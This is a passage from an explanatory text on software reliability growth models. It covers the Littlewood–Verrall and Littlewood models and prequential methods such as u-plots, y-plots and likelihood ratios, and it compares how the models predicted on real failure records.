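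For the first release, the predicted failure rate was at most 13% too high over two years. For the second, it was 5% too high after one year. These are impressive results for such long-range forecasts, but they cover only two releases of one kind of product and depended on knowing θ from earlier releases. A team working on a new product has to estimate θ from the same early failures as r₀, and those failures may not yet show how quickly the improvement will slow.

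## How does the Littlewood–Verrall model allow for uncertain repairs?

In the Jelinski–Moranda model and both of Musa's, once the analyst has set the parameters, the failure rate follows a fixed course and falls with every repair. Real repairs are less predictable, because some fail or make the program worse, and even the successful ones lower the failure rate by unknown amounts. Littlewood and Verrall (1973), in *A Bayesian Reliability Growth Model for Computer Software*, therefore treated the failure rate after each repair as a random quantity. They used only the running times between failures as data, and did not use the program's internal structure.

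### From an uncertain rate to a Pareto distribution

Farr describes debugging in this model as producing a sequence of programs, each an attempt to improve on the one before. It is uncertain which inputs the current program will receive and how well the last repair went, and the model has a probability distribution for each.

1. If the program's failure rate is λ, the time to its next failure has an exponential distribution, so the chance of running for a time t without failure is e^(−λt).
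2. The rate λ before the i-th failure comes from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities. Its density is ψ(i)^α λ^(α−1) e^(−ψ(i)λ) / Γ(α), where Γ(α) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average rate is α/ψ(i).
3. The quantity ψ(i) changes as repairs proceed, usually along a straight line, ψ(i) = b₁ + b₂i. If b₂ is positive, ψ(i) rises and lower failure rates become more likely.

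Since nobody knows λ, the prediction is an average of e^(−λt) over all its possible values, weighted by the gamma density. Multiplying the density by e^(−λt) only changes ψ(i) to ψ(i) + t in the exponent, so the average has a simple form:

P(Tᵢ > t) = (ψ(i) / (ψ(i) + t))^α.

This is a Pareto distribution. Its median is ψ(i)(2^(1/α) − 1), and its mean is ψ(i)/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1. If α is 1 or less, very long times are so probable that the mean is infinite, but the median still exists.

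Suppose that α = 3 and ψ(i) = 100 + 20i, with time in hours. Before the tenth failure, ψ is 300, so the average failure rate is 3/300, or 0.01 per hour. The mean time to failure is 150 hours and the median is 78. Before the twentieth failure, ψ is 500, so the average rate falls to 0.006 per hour, the mean time to failure rises to 250 hours and the median rises to 130.

If the rate before the tenth failure were known to be exactly 0.01, the time to failure would be exponential, with a mean of 100 hours and a median of 69. The two forecasts hardly differ for short runs. The chance of a failure within 10 hours is 9.4% under the Pareto distribution and 9.5% under the exponential. For long runs they differ greatly:

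| | Pareto, average rate 0.01 | Exponential, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 78 hours | 69 hours |
| Mean | 150 hours | 100 hours |
| Chance of 500 hours without failure | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| Chance of 1,000 hours without failure | 1.2% | 0.005% |

The tail is longer because the true rate may be well below average. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.005 or 0.015. A program with the lower rate has an 8.2% chance of surviving 500 hours, and one with the higher rate has almost none. The average of the two is 4.1%, six times the chance for a program whose rate is certainly 0.01.

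For the same reason, the predicted reliability rises while the program runs without failing. A long run without failure is evidence that the last repair left a low failure rate. After t hours without a failure, the expected rate is α/(ψ(i) + t). In the example, it starts at 0.01 and halves after 300 hours without any further repair. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, the rate stays the same until the next failure.

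### Repairs that make matters worse

A rising ψ(i) makes improvement probable but not certain. In the example, the chance that the true failure rate is below 0.01 is 58% before the tenth failure, 62% before the eleventh and 88% before the twentieth. But the model treats successive rates as independent, so any rate may be higher than the one before it. With these parameters, the repair after the tenth failure has a 47% chance of making the program less reliable, and the rate before the twentieth failure has a 28% chance of being higher than the rate before the tenth.

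How often such setbacks occur depends on α. If α were 30 and ψ(i) were ten times as large, the average rates would be the same, but individual rates would vary much less around them. A single repair would still have about a 40% chance of raising the rate, because ψ(i) changes little from one repair to the next. The chance of a higher rate after ten repairs would be under 3%.

Musa's fault reduction factor also allows for bad repairs, but only on average. It changes the total number of failures the analyst expects, and the failure rate still falls smoothly. In the Littlewood–Verrall model, uncertainty about each repair widens the predictive distribution.

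Independence also means that a bad repair has no lasting effect. The next repair brings a new rate from the next gamma distribution, whatever the current rate is. This assumption is reasonable if a bad repair introduces a fault that causes frequent failures, since that fault will probably cause the next failure and then be repaired. It is less reasonable if hurried repairs make the code harder to understand, so that one bad repair leads to others.

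The model can also describe a program that is getting worse. If b₂ is negative, ψ(i) falls and the expected failure rate rises, but only for a limited number of failures, because ψ(i) must stay positive. Littlewood and Sofer suggest a more general model of this kind for records like Musa's System 5, where the Jelinski–Moranda model repeatedly gave an infinite estimate of the number of faults.

### Faults with different rates

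The Littlewood–Verrall model represents a program by a failure rate that changes at each repair, without modelling individual faults. Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, returned to the idea of a program with a finite number of faults, N, but dropped the assumption that every fault causes failures at the same rate. Nagel and Skrivan's report on the Boeing experiments appeared shortly afterwards and showed how much these rates could differ.

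In this model each fault has its own constant rate φ, and the N rates are drawn independently from one gamma distribution with parameters α and β. Programmers remove each fault perfectly when it first causes a failure. Faults with high rates tend to cause failures earlier, so the faults that remain tend to have low rates.

A program might have 50 faults that each cause a failure once in 10 hours on average and 50 that each do so once in 1,000 hours. After 20 hours, about 7 of the first kind and 49 of the second remain. The average failure rate per remaining fault has fallen from 0.051 to 0.013 per hour, although no individual fault's rate has changed.

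The gamma distribution turns this into a formula. Before testing, the density of a fault's rate is proportional to φ^(α−1) e^(−βφ). A fault with rate φ has a chance e^(−φτ) of causing no failure during a running time τ. By Bayes' theorem, the density for a fault that has survived that long is proportional to the product of the two,

φ^(α−1) e^(−(β+τ)φ).

The rate of a surviving fault again has a gamma distribution, with β + τ in place of β, so its expected value falls from α/β at the start to α/(β + τ). If i − 1 of the N faults have been removed, the program's expected failure rate is (N − i + 1)α/(β + τ), and the time to the next failure again has a Pareto distribution.

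Each repair lowers the expected failure rate by α/(β + τ), an amount that shrinks as testing goes on. Take a program with 40 faults, α = 0.5 and β = 50 hours:

| Running time so far (hours) | Expected faults left | Expected rate per remaining fault (per hour) | Program's failure rate (per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| 150 | 20 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 1,200 | 8 | 0.0004 | 0.0032 |

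Removing half of the faults cuts the program's failure rate to an eighth. If every fault had a rate of 0.01, removing half of them would only halve the program's failure rate.

The difference matters most for demanding targets. Suppose that 150 hours have passed and 20 faults remain. Reaching 0.0032 failures per hour takes about 1,050 more hours under Littlewood's model, and about 1,100 if the 20 faults all have a rate of 0.0025 per hour. Reaching 0.0004 takes 4,800 more hours under Littlewood's model, but only 1,930 with equal rates. An analyst who wrongly assumed equal rates would therefore estimate the time to the first target about right but underestimate the time to the second by more than half.

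The Jelinski–Moranda model is a limiting case of Littlewood's model. If the gamma distribution narrows until all its probability lies at one value of φ, every fault has that rate, and a failure-free run no longer changes the forecast. Like the Jelinski–Moranda model, Littlewood's model assumes that repairs never introduce new faults. It therefore allows for uncertainty about how much a repair helps but, unlike the Littlewood–Verrall model, not for a repair that does harm.

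### In what sense are these models Bayesian?

The Littlewood–Verrall model uses a probability distribution to express uncertainty about the program's current failure rate. In Littlewood's model, the distribution describes how fault rates vary, and Bayes' theorem updates it for the faults that have survived. Farr classes both models as Bayesian for this reason and because confidence in the program can grow during a failure-free run as well as at a repair.

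However, the distributions have parameters of their own, and analysts usually estimate these by maximum likelihood. For the Littlewood–Verrall model, the likelihood of n failures is the product of their Pareto densities,

∏ αψ(i)^α / (ψ(i) + tᵢ)^(α+1), for i = 1 to n.

For any given b₁ and b₂, the best value of α is n / Σ ln(1 + tᵢ/ψ(i)), so a computer only has to search for b₁ and b₂. The analyst then puts all three estimates into the Pareto formula as if they were the true values. The formula's long tail reflects uncertainty about the failure rate but not about the three estimates, so a prediction from a short record can still be too confident.

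The original method was somewhat more Bayesian. Farr reports that Littlewood and Verrall gave α a uniform prior distribution and averaged over it, then estimated b₁ and b₂ from the data. For Littlewood's model, Abdel-Ghaly found a full Bayesian analysis very hard because of how β enters the formulas. He developed a "semi-Bayesian" version, which averages over α and the product Nα but still estimates β by maximum likelihood. Like the Bayesian version of Jelinski–Moranda, it gives a probability that the program is now free of faults.

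### Is ψ(i) arbitrary?

In Farr's interpretation, ψ(i) describes the programmer's quality and the task's difficulty, and rises faster for a better programmer. The analyst doesn't measure either one directly, but chooses a formula for ψ(i) and estimates its parameters from the failures, which also depend on how the testers work and which faults they happen to find. The gamma distribution is also a convenient choice because it makes the averages easy to calculate.

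Jelinski and Moranda justified their straight line on the grounds that the rate is proportional to the number of faults left, but no comparable argument leads to ψ(i) = b₁ + b₂i. Farr lists a quadratic alternative, b₁ + b₂i², and reports that Littlewood found the linear form better on one set of data. *Bayesian Inference for Littlewood-Verrall Reliability Model* considers both constant and linear forms of ψ(i), and notes that the likelihood depends heavily on the choice of form.

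The choice between a straight line and a quadratic curve can greatly change later predictions even if it barely affects the next one. A quadratic curve that matches the example's straight line at the tenth and twentieth failures gives a median wait of 137 hours before the twenty-first failure, compared with 135 for the straight line. The median wait before the hundredth failure is about 1,790 hours with the quadratic curve and 546 with the straight line.

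An analyst can also change which parameter of the gamma distribution carries the growth. Keiller, Littlewood, Miller and Sofer described such a variant in 1983, now known as the Keiller–Littlewood model. It keeps the second parameter fixed at β and lets the shape fall with each repair, following the formula 1/(a₁ + a₂i) in the version that Abdel-Ghaly uses. Both models can have exactly the same average failure rate at every stage and still give different predictions. With β = 300, a₁ = 1/9 and a₂ = 1/45, the variant matches the average rates in the earlier example:

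| Next failure | Average failure rate (per hour) | Littlewood–Verrall median and mean (hours) | Keiller–Littlewood median and mean (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.01 | 78 and 150 | 78 and 150 |
| 20th | 0.006 | 130 and 250 | 141 and 375 |
| 40th | 0.0033 | 234 and 450 | 300 and infinite |

In the Littlewood–Verrall model, the spread of possible failure rates stays proportional to their average. In the variant, the spread shrinks more slowly than the average, so the predictive distribution's tail grows longer. By the fortieth failure, the shape parameter has fallen to 1 and the distribution no longer has a finite mean.

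Littlewood responded to such difficulties by judging models on how well they work. In *Theories of Software Reliability* (1980), he criticised the assumptions of the early fault-counting models and set out minimum requirements for checking a model against real data. If ψ(i) rises too slowly, for example, the program will keep running for longer than the model predicts, and an analyst can detect the pattern without knowing what ψ(i) represents. On real failure records, the Littlewood–Verrall model has tended to be pessimistic. Littlewood and Sofer advise users to check any model's predictions on their own data. They caution that users can usually detect a grossly unsuitable model this way but can never prove that a model is correct.

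## How can a reliability prediction be checked?

Suppose a prediction system gives an exponential distribution with a median of 100 seconds for the time to the next failure, and the program fails after 20 seconds. The prediction could still be right, because it implies a 13% chance of failure within 20 seconds. Testing it directly would take many failure times from the same version of the program, but the program is repaired after each failure, so each version provides only one. Abdel-Ghaly points out that the true distribution remains unknown even after the failure, so any check has to combine many predictions.

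Like a weather forecast, a reliability prediction is hard to check against a single outcome. One dry day does not refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, but rain should follow about 70 of every 100 such forecasts. Reliability predictions are harder to combine because each gives a whole probability distribution, and the distributions change as the program improves.

### Dawid's prequential approach

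The statistician Philip Dawid developed a general theory for judging forecasts of this kind. In *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), he named it the prequential approach, from "predictive" and "sequential". At each step, the forecaster uses the data so far to forecast the next observation, then sees the outcome. The prequential principle is that any assessment of the forecaster should depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that followed.

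Dawid's lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, treat the forecaster as a black box whose underlying theory may be true or false. A reliability model can therefore earn or lose trust through the accuracy of its predictions, whether or not its assumptions are realistic.

Another way to judge a growth model is to fit its curve to the whole failure record and see how closely they agree, but this compares the curve with the same failures used to fit it. A close fit at the end is also little evidence of how accurate the model's predictions would have been earlier, because its estimates can change as more failures are recorded. On System 1, for example, the Jelinski–Moranda estimate of the initial number of faults more than doubled between failures 40 and 130.

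*Prequential Analysis*, a tutorial abstract, calls the resulting over-optimism "substitution bias". One-step-ahead forecasts avoid it because no observation contributes to its own forecast. They also don't automatically favor complicated models. With an extra parameter, a curve can always fit past data at least as well, but if the parameter captures only chance fluctuations, the next forecast will tend to be worse.

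To apply the method to System 1, Abdel-Ghaly used the first 35 inter-failure times to predict the 36th, the first 36 to predict the 37th, and so on to the end of the record. This gave 101 predictions from each prediction system to compare with the observed times.

### The u-plot

The first step is to put all the outcomes on a common scale. If F is the predictive distribution and t is the time later observed, then

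u = F(t)

is the probability that the system gave to a time no longer than t. A u of 0.5 means that the outcome equalled the predicted median, and a u of 0.95 means that the program ran for longer than the system thought at all likely.

Suppose a system predicts an exponential distribution with a median of 100 seconds four times in a row, so that u = 1 − 2^(−t/100).

| Observed time (seconds) | u |
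|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13 |
| 150 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 0.24 |
| 60 | 0.34 |

If a system's predictions are correct, the u values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1, a quarter below 0.25, and so on. This holds even if every predictive distribution is different, so u values from different stages of debugging can go on the same graph. Dawid adds that the values should be independent of one another. Neither property depends on the true distributions, so a tester can check for both without knowing them.

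The u-plot shows how evenly the n values of u are spread between 0 and 1. A line starts at the bottom left and steps up by 1/n at each value along the horizontal axis, so its height at any point is the fraction of values up to that point. For perfect predictions, the line should stay close to the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right.

In the example, the line rises to 0.25 at u = 0.13, to 0.5 at 0.24, to 0.75 at 0.34 and to 1 at 0.65. It is furthest from the diagonal just after the third step, where the gap is 0.75 − 0.34, or about 0.41. Three quarters of the outcomes fell in a range to which the system had given a probability of only 34%. This largest vertical gap is called the Kolmogorov distance. (Brocklehurst uses steps of 1/(n+1) instead, which would make the gap 0.26. With 100 predictions, the two conventions differ by no more than 0.01.)

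A plot above the diagonal suggests optimism. An optimistic system gives too much probability to long times, so the actual times tend to fall in the lower part of its distributions. This produces too many small values of u, and the line climbs too early. A plot below the diagonal suggests pessimism. An S-shaped plot could mean that the system is optimistic about short times and pessimistic about long ones, but Brocklehurst warns that in practice this shape often appears because the errors changed during the record.

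Four points are too few to support a conclusion, however. Even perfect predictions would give a gap of 0.41 or more in about 40% of such experiments, and the gap would have to reach 0.62 to be significant at the 5% level. With 101 predictions, the threshold falls to about 0.135.

Even then, a moderate bias can be hard to detect. Suppose that the true and predicted distributions are both exponential, but the system always overstates the mean time to failure by the same percentage:

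| Mean overstated by | Largest gap expected in the u-plot | Predictions needed for that gap to be significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.08 | about 275 |
| 50% | 0.15 | about 85 |
| 100% | 0.25 | about 30 |

Many failure records are too short to reveal an error of 25%. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, part of an exchange on the system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) objected that larger datasets are needed to validate the u-plot and called it "an idea in waiting". The table partly supports his concern. A good u-plot from 30 predictions rules out only large, consistent errors, though a bad one is still informative.

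### The y-plot

The u-plot ignores the order of the predictions, so errors in opposite directions at different times can cancel. Suppose a system makes 100 exponential predictions. For the first 50, the true mean time to failure is half the predicted mean, so the system is too optimistic. For the last 50, the true mean is twice the predicted mean, so it is too pessimistic. The early u values are mostly small and the late ones mostly large, but together they are spread fairly evenly. The expected u-plot stays within about 0.065 of the diagonal, well below the 5% threshold of 0.136.

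The y-plot is designed to reveal such changes. It starts by transforming each u into

x = −ln(1 − u).

For an exponential prediction, x is the time the program ran before failing, divided by the predicted mean. If the predictions are correct, the x values behave like the gaps between events in a Poisson process with a rate of 1, whether or not the predictive distributions are exponential.

The analyst next adds up the x values in their original order and divides each running total by the final total to get the y values. In the example of four predictions, the x values are 0.14, 1.04, 0.28 and 0.42, which add up to 1.87, so the y values are 0.07, 0.63, 0.78 and 1. The last y value is always 1, so it contains no information, but the others should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the predictions are correct. The analyst plots them in the same way as the u values and again measures the largest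 gap from the diagonal.

In the example of 100 predictions, the first 50 values of x average 0.5 and the last 50 average 2. The first half therefore contributes about 25 to the total and the second half about 100. After half of the predictions, y is only 25/125, or 0.2, so the plot is at a height of 0.5 where the diagonal is at 0.2. This gap of 0.3 is far too large to be due to chance.

Dividing by the total also prevents the y-plot from detecting a constant error. If a system with exponential predictions always gives twice the true mean, every x is half what it should be, and the y values do not change. The u-plot detects this error, so analysts use both plots.

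Abdel-Ghaly describes the y-plot as a crude test that can detect only fairly slow changes. For example, the y-plot of the Jelinski–Moranda predictions for System 1 is close to a straight line up to about failure 90, then changes slope where the predictions became heavily optimistic. Yet its distance from the diagonal is not significant even at the 10% level. An analyst should therefore look at the plot's shape as well as its distance from the diagonal, and can also plot each u against its position in the record.

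### Noise

Both plots can look good even when the predictions have a serious fault. Suppose the system in the last example makes the same 100 errors, but alternates between doubling the true mean and halving it, so every prediction is still wrong by a factor of two. The u-plot is unchanged, because only the order of the u values differs. The y-plot is now good as well, because optimistic and pessimistic predictions are evenly mixed throughout the record.

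Statisticians call such unnecessary variation noise. Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood proposed a simple measure of it, based on successive predicted medians m₁, m₂, and so on. For each prediction after the first, the analyst calculates

|mᵢ/mᵢ₋₁ − 1|

and adds up the results. Medians of 100, 150 and 100 seconds, for example, give 0.5 + 0.33, or 0.83. A second measure does the same with the predicted failure rates. Neither has a threshold for what counts as too noisy, so they are useful only for comparing systems on the same record.

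A larger problem is that these measures depend only on the predictions, so a system that gave the same median every time would score zero, the best possible score. If a bad repair halves a program's reliability, an accurate system should change its prediction sharply, but this will worsen its score.

An earlier measure, which Braun and Paine proposed in 1977, does use the outcomes. It is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted means and the observed times, divided by a measure of how much the observed times vary. Braun and Paine claimed that any useful model should score below 1. In some models, such as Littlewood–Verrall, the predicted mean can be infinite, and an analyst then has to substitute another figure, such as the reciprocal of the current failure rate. A few very long times can also dominate the score because the differences are squared, and the score uses only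 the mean of the predictive distribution.

For records that give only failure counts, Abdel-Ghaly uses a chi-square test. For each period, the analyst squares the difference between the observed and predicted numbers of failures and divides by the predicted number. If the predictions are correct, the sum should be close to the number of periods, and a much larger sum is evidence against them.

### Prequential likelihood

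The most general of these methods uses the probability density that each prediction gave to the outcome. The density is high where the system considered outcomes likely and low where it considered them unlikely. The prequential likelihood is the product of these densities over the whole series of predictions:

PL = f₁(t₁) × f₂(t₂) × … × fₙ(tₙ),

where fᵢ is the predictive density for the i-th outcome, calculated only from earlier data. This differs from the likelihood that analysts maximise to estimate a model's parameters, which applies one set of values to the whole record.

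The prequential likelihood means little by itself, because its size depends on the number of outcomes and the units of time. What matters is the ratio between two systems. Suppose that a rival system had predicted an exponential distribution with a median of 50 seconds for each of the four outcomes above:

| Observed time (seconds) | Density with median 100 | Density with median 50 | Ratio in the rival's favour | Running product |
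|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0060 | 0.0105 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 150 | 0.0025 | 0.0017 | 0.71 | 1.23 |
| 40 | 0.0053 | 0.0080 | 1.52 | 1.87 |
| 60 | 0.0046 | 0.0060 | 1.32 | 2.46 |

The comparison favors the rival model by about 2.5 to 1. That model did better on the three short runs but worse on the 150-second run, to which it had assigned a low probability.

Dawid and Vovk's *Prequential probability* interprets such a ratio in terms of betting. A gambler starts with £1 and bets on each outcome at odds that the first forecaster considers fair, using the rival's probabilities to choose the bets. Each outcome multiplies the gambler's money by the ratio of the two densities, so here it ends at £2.46. If the first forecaster's probabilities are correct, the chance that the gambler ever reaches £100 is at most 1 in 100. A ratio of 100 is therefore strong evidence against the first forecaster, while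 2.46 is very weak evidence. An analyst who compares one system with ten rivals should require a ratio about ten times as high, because one of the ten might do well by luck.

Brocklehurst plots the logarithm of the ratio after each failure and looks for a steady rise or fall. A steady rise means that one system is predicting better throughout, but a single jump may come from one unusual outcome. The most extreme case is a system that predicts the program will never fail again, as the Jelinski–Moranda model did repeatedly for Musa's System 3. This prediction assigns zero density to every finite failure time, so one more failure reduces the product to zero, and it stays there however accurate the later predictions are.

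The ratio penalises both bias and noise. If a system is consistently optimistic, the outcomes keep falling in the lower part of its distributions, and a system with better-placed distributions gives them higher densities. A noisy system sometimes places its distributions too far to the left and sometimes too far to the right, and both errors lower the density it gives to the outcomes. Over 100 predictions, the ratio would typically favour a perfect system by about 70 billion to 1 over the system that alternately doubled and halved the true mean, even though the latter passes both the u-plot and the y-plot. Abdel-Ghaly adds that the ratio also penalises a system whose predictions are too smooth when the program's reliability really fluctuates, which the measures based on medians and rates cannot do.

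In practice, no perfect system is available for comparison, so the ratio can only rank the systems that are. Suppose that two more systems had predicted medians of 1,000 and 10,000 seconds for the four outcomes. The ratio would favour the first by more than 8,000 to 1, although its median was over six times the longest observed time. A very high ratio is therefore good evidence that the losing system is wrong, but not that the winner is right. Littlewood draws a similar distinction in the exchange with Jones, calling the u-plot a kind of "absolute" assessment of one model and the likelihood a means of comparing several.

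### Miller's worthless predictor

In 1983 the statistician Douglas Miller devised a predictor to show how misleading good plots can be. It assumes the next inter-failure time is exponentially distributed and estimates the mean from only the most recent inter-failure time or, in a second version, from the average of the last two.

The second version would have made these estimates for three successive failures of System 1:

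| Failure | Previous two times (seconds) | Estimated mean (seconds) | Observed time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 | 482 and 5,509 | 2,996 | 100 |
| 125 | 5,509 and 100 | 2,805 | 10 |
| 126 | 100 and 10 | 55 | 1,071 |

One long run without failure made the predictor far too optimistic for the next two failures, and two short runs then made it far too pessimistic. A manager could not use such predictions, but the two kinds of error roughly balance over the whole record. The predictor also tracks the growth in reliability, because it uses the two most recent times between failures.

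Abdel-Ghaly reports a u-plot distance of 0.078 and a y-plot distance of 0.069 for Miller's procedure on System 1. Neither is significant at the 10% level, and both are much better than the distances for the Jelinski–Moranda and Littlewood–Verrall models. An analyst who used only the two plots would have chosen Miller's procedure over either model, even though it is worthless as a predictor.

Abdel-Ghaly used the likelihood ratio to compare the second version with the Jelinski–Moranda and Littlewood–Verrall models, starting at failure 36. By failure 45, the ratio was 4 to 1 in favour of Jelinski–Moranda and about 3 to 1 in favour of Littlewood–Verrall, which might have been luck. By failure 65, the ratios were 158 to 1 and 517 to 1, and by failure 135 they were more than a million to 1 and 390 billion to 1. The likelihood ratio thus rejected the second version, even against Jelinski–Moranda,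 which was badly biased on the same record.

A stricter use of u values could also have exposed the flaw in Miller's predictor. Dawid requires good forecasts to match the outcomes both overall and in any subset that an analyst selects by a rule using only past information. His weather-forecasting example is every third day after two rainy days on which the forecast chance of rain was below 50%. For Miller's predictor, an analyst could make one u-plot for the predictions that followed two unusually long times and another for those that followed two unusually short ones. The first plot should show strong optimism and the second strong pessimism. However, each subset contains fewer predictions, and most software failure records are already short.

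## How accurate have the models been on real failure data?

For years, researchers compared growth models mainly by debating their assumptions. In 1983 Keiller, Littlewood, Miller and Sofer instead compared the predictions of several models with real failure records. Some predictions were quite good, but others were extremely poor, notably those of the Jelinski–Moranda model fitted by maximum likelihood. Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood compared ten models in 1986. Abdel-Ghaly's thesis of the same year gives the results for each failure record, with each prediction of the next inter-failure time scored against the actual time.

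### Three records that showed growth

Abdel-Ghaly began with three failure records that gave the models a good chance of predicting accurately, because each was reasonably long and clearly showed reliability growth. One was Musa's System 1, another came from a program that failed 86 times, and the third covered 207 failures of a British Aerospace system, some of them due to hardware design faults. The table shows the results for three of the ten models.

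| Record | Score | Jelinski–Moranda | Littlewood–Verrall | Littlewood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 (101 predictions) | u-plot distance | 0.190* | 0.144* | 0.081 |
| | Negative log likelihood | 770.3 | 764.9 | 761.4 |
| 86-failure record (56 predictions) | u-plot distance | 0.121 | 0.168 | 0.130 |
| | Negative log likelihood | 466.2 | 465.5 | 465.4 |
| British Aerospace (127 predictions) | u-plot distance | 0.083 | 0.087 | 0.070 |
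| | Negative log likelihood | 711.0 | 711.8 | 710.9 |

An asterisk marks a bias significant at the 5% level. The likelihood is the prequential likelihood, and a lower figure is better. Only figures in the same row are comparable. A difference of 1 is a likelihood ratio of 2.7 to 1 in favour of the better model, and a difference of 5 is a ratio of about 150 to 1.

On System 1, the Jelinski–Moranda predictions were too optimistic and the Littlewood–Verrall predictions too pessimistic, with u-plot distances of 0.19 and 0.144. If all the distributions were exponential, these distances would correspond to overstating the mean time to failure by about 70% throughout and understating it by about a third. The equivalence is only rough, since the Jelinski–Moranda errors were concentrated after failure 90. Littlewood's model, in which faults have different rates, showed no significant bias. Its likelihood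 was about 33 times that of Littlewood–Verrall and about 7,000 times that of Jelinski–Moranda. Even the larger ratio built up over many predictions, with Littlewood's model giving each outcome a density only about 9% higher on average.

On the 86-failure record, by contrast, the Jelinski–Moranda predictions showed no significant bias, and their likelihood was within a factor of 2.4 of the best. Littlewood–Verrall was again pessimistic, though its bias was significant only at the 10% level. With 56 predictions, the u-plot distance must reach about 0.18 to be significant at the 5% level, so even the bias that Littlewood–Verrall showed on System 1 would not have been significant at that level here.

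Nearly all the models did well on the British Aerospace record. Nine of the ten had likelihoods within a factor of nine of one another, and the power law did worst, with a likelihood about 1/58 of the best model's. Even the Jelinski–Moranda estimates of the initial number of faults were plausible. From failure 140 onwards, they stayed between 244 and 257 at the points Abdel-Ghaly lists, whereas on System 1 they climbed steadily. Earlier estimates were less stable. The estimate was 359 after 100 failures and 183 after 120, which was too low because the system went on to fail 207 times.

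### A lead that changed hands

The overall scores for System 1 hide how much the comparison moved during the record. Abdel-Ghaly gives the running likelihood ratio between Jelinski–Moranda and Littlewood–Verrall:

| Up to failure | Model ahead | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Jelinski–Moranda | 1.2 to 1 |
| 75 | Littlewood–Verrall | 10 to 1 |
| 95 | Jelinski–Moranda | 6.5 to 1 |
| 105 | Littlewood–Verrall | 11 to 1 |
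| 115 | Littlewood–Verrall | 560 to 1 |
| 135 | Littlewood–Verrall | 840 to 1 |

An analyst choosing between the two models would have picked Littlewood–Verrall at failure 75, Jelinski–Moranda at failure 95 and Littlewood–Verrall again at failure 105. A ten-to-one lead disappeared within 20 failures, so a lead of that size is not a safe basis for choosing a model. The later lead was much larger and lasted to the end of the record.

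The exact ratio is uncertain. The scores for all 101 predictions, which include one more failure than the 840 to 1 figure, imply a ratio of about 220 to 1, and a single failure is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Either ratio is strong evidence against the Jelinski–Moranda predictions.

Abdel-Ghaly suggests that analysts might get better predictions by combining two or more prediction systems, using the prequential likelihood to decide how to combine them. This would avoid an abrupt switch each time a different system became the most accurate, but he left the idea for future work.

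### No best model

Abdel-Ghaly concludes that no model is a universal "best buy". In his comparison of likelihood scores on sixteen records of times between failures, Littlewood's model had the best score on nine, counting its maximum-likelihood, semi-Bayesian and Poisson-process versions together. It tied for best on a tenth with the Bayesian version of Jelinski–Moranda, which had the best score on two other records. Keiller–Littlewood had the best score on three and Littlewood–Verrall on one.

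The Goel–Okumoto, power law, Weibull and original Jelinski–Moranda models never came first, though some of the margins were tiny. On one record of 45 failures, Jelinski–Moranda came second with a likelihood only 1% below the top model's.

Littlewood's model is therefore a reasonable first choice, but it can still fail badly. On Musa's System 6 data, all three versions of the model were heavily biased, and only Littlewood–Verrall and Keiller–Littlewood gave acceptable u-plots and y-plots. The data includes one exceptionally long inter-failure time, which disturbed the other models' predictions. Abdel-Ghaly considers resistance to such outliers important because software failure data is often of poor quality.

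The direction of the errors was more consistent than the ranking. Abdel-Ghaly divides the models into two groups:

- The optimistic group contains the Jelinski–Moranda, Goel–Okumoto, Littlewood and Weibull models, along with their variants. Littlewood's model belongs here, but its predictions were close to reality on most records.
- The pessimistic group contains the Littlewood–Verrall and Keiller–Littlewood models and the power law.

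All of the models in the optimistic group, and none in the pessimistic group, assume a finite number of faults or expected failures. This may explain part of the division, since a model with a finite total can predict too early that few failures remain.

The division between optimistic and pessimistic models does not hold for every record. On the 86-failure record, the Goel–Okumoto predictions were even more pessimistic than those of Littlewood–Verrall, with a u-plot distance of 0.271. The observed failures were also about 2,000 times less likely under Goel–Okumoto than under Jelinski–Moranda, although the two models have the same average curve and Lyu treats them as interchangeable in practice. On Musa's SS4 record, the power law was too optimistic. An analyst therefore can't safely correct a prediction just by knowing which group the model belongs to.

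The ranking of the models also depends on the measure used. On System 1, Abdel-Ghaly ranked the ten models on six measures: two of noise, the Braun–Paine score, the u-plot, the y-plot and the prequential likelihood. Five models came first on at least one measure. For example, the smoothest predictions came from models with significant bias, while the Weibull model had the smallest u-plot distance but fairly noisy predictions.

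Converting the record to counts of failures per period also changed some results. Littlewood–Verrall had a significant bias on the original times, but its u-plot distance was now acceptable, at 0.101. The distance for Littlewood's model was 0.226, which was significant, though this model still had the higher likelihood, by about 70 to 1. Accurate predictions should score about 42 in the chi-square test. Littlewood–Verrall and Littlewood both did well, scoring 36 and 43, while Jelinski–Moranda scored 109.

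On some records, no model was good enough to trust. All the predictions for SS4 were significantly biased, and all those for Musa's System 27 had significant y-plot distances. In a record from a project that Moek studied, the inter-failure times jumped about 20 predictions into the test, and the shortest time after that point was three times as long as the longest before it. No growth model could have predicted such a jump from the earlier times. Abdel-Ghaly suggests that an analyst who knew the cause might do better to use only the later data.

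His advice is to try many prediction systems on the program in question and use whichever, if any, has predicted adequately so far. A project can follow this advice only after it has recorded enough failures to tell the systems apart. Abdel-Ghaly also warns that the advice applies only to the kind of prediction the analyst has checked.

### Predicting the rest of the record

Keiller and Miller tested longer forecasts in a study that Miller reprinted in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (1991). They took failure records from 20 programs and cut each record off at 10%, 20% and so on to 90% of its total execution time. At each of these 180 points, they fitted six curves by maximum likelihood and used each curve to forecast how many failures the rest of the record would contain.

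They measured each error as a percentage of the number of failures that actually followed. A forecast of 15 failures when 10 occurred is an error of +50%, and a forecast of 5 is an error of −50%. The averages over all 180 points were as follows:

| Curve | Average error, with sign | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | +114% | 122% |
| Exponential (as in Musa's basic model) | −20% | 71% |
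| Logarithmic | +36% | 65% |
| Pareto (from Littlewood's model) | −16% | 80% |
| General power | +74% | 93% |
| Weibull | +1% | 98% |

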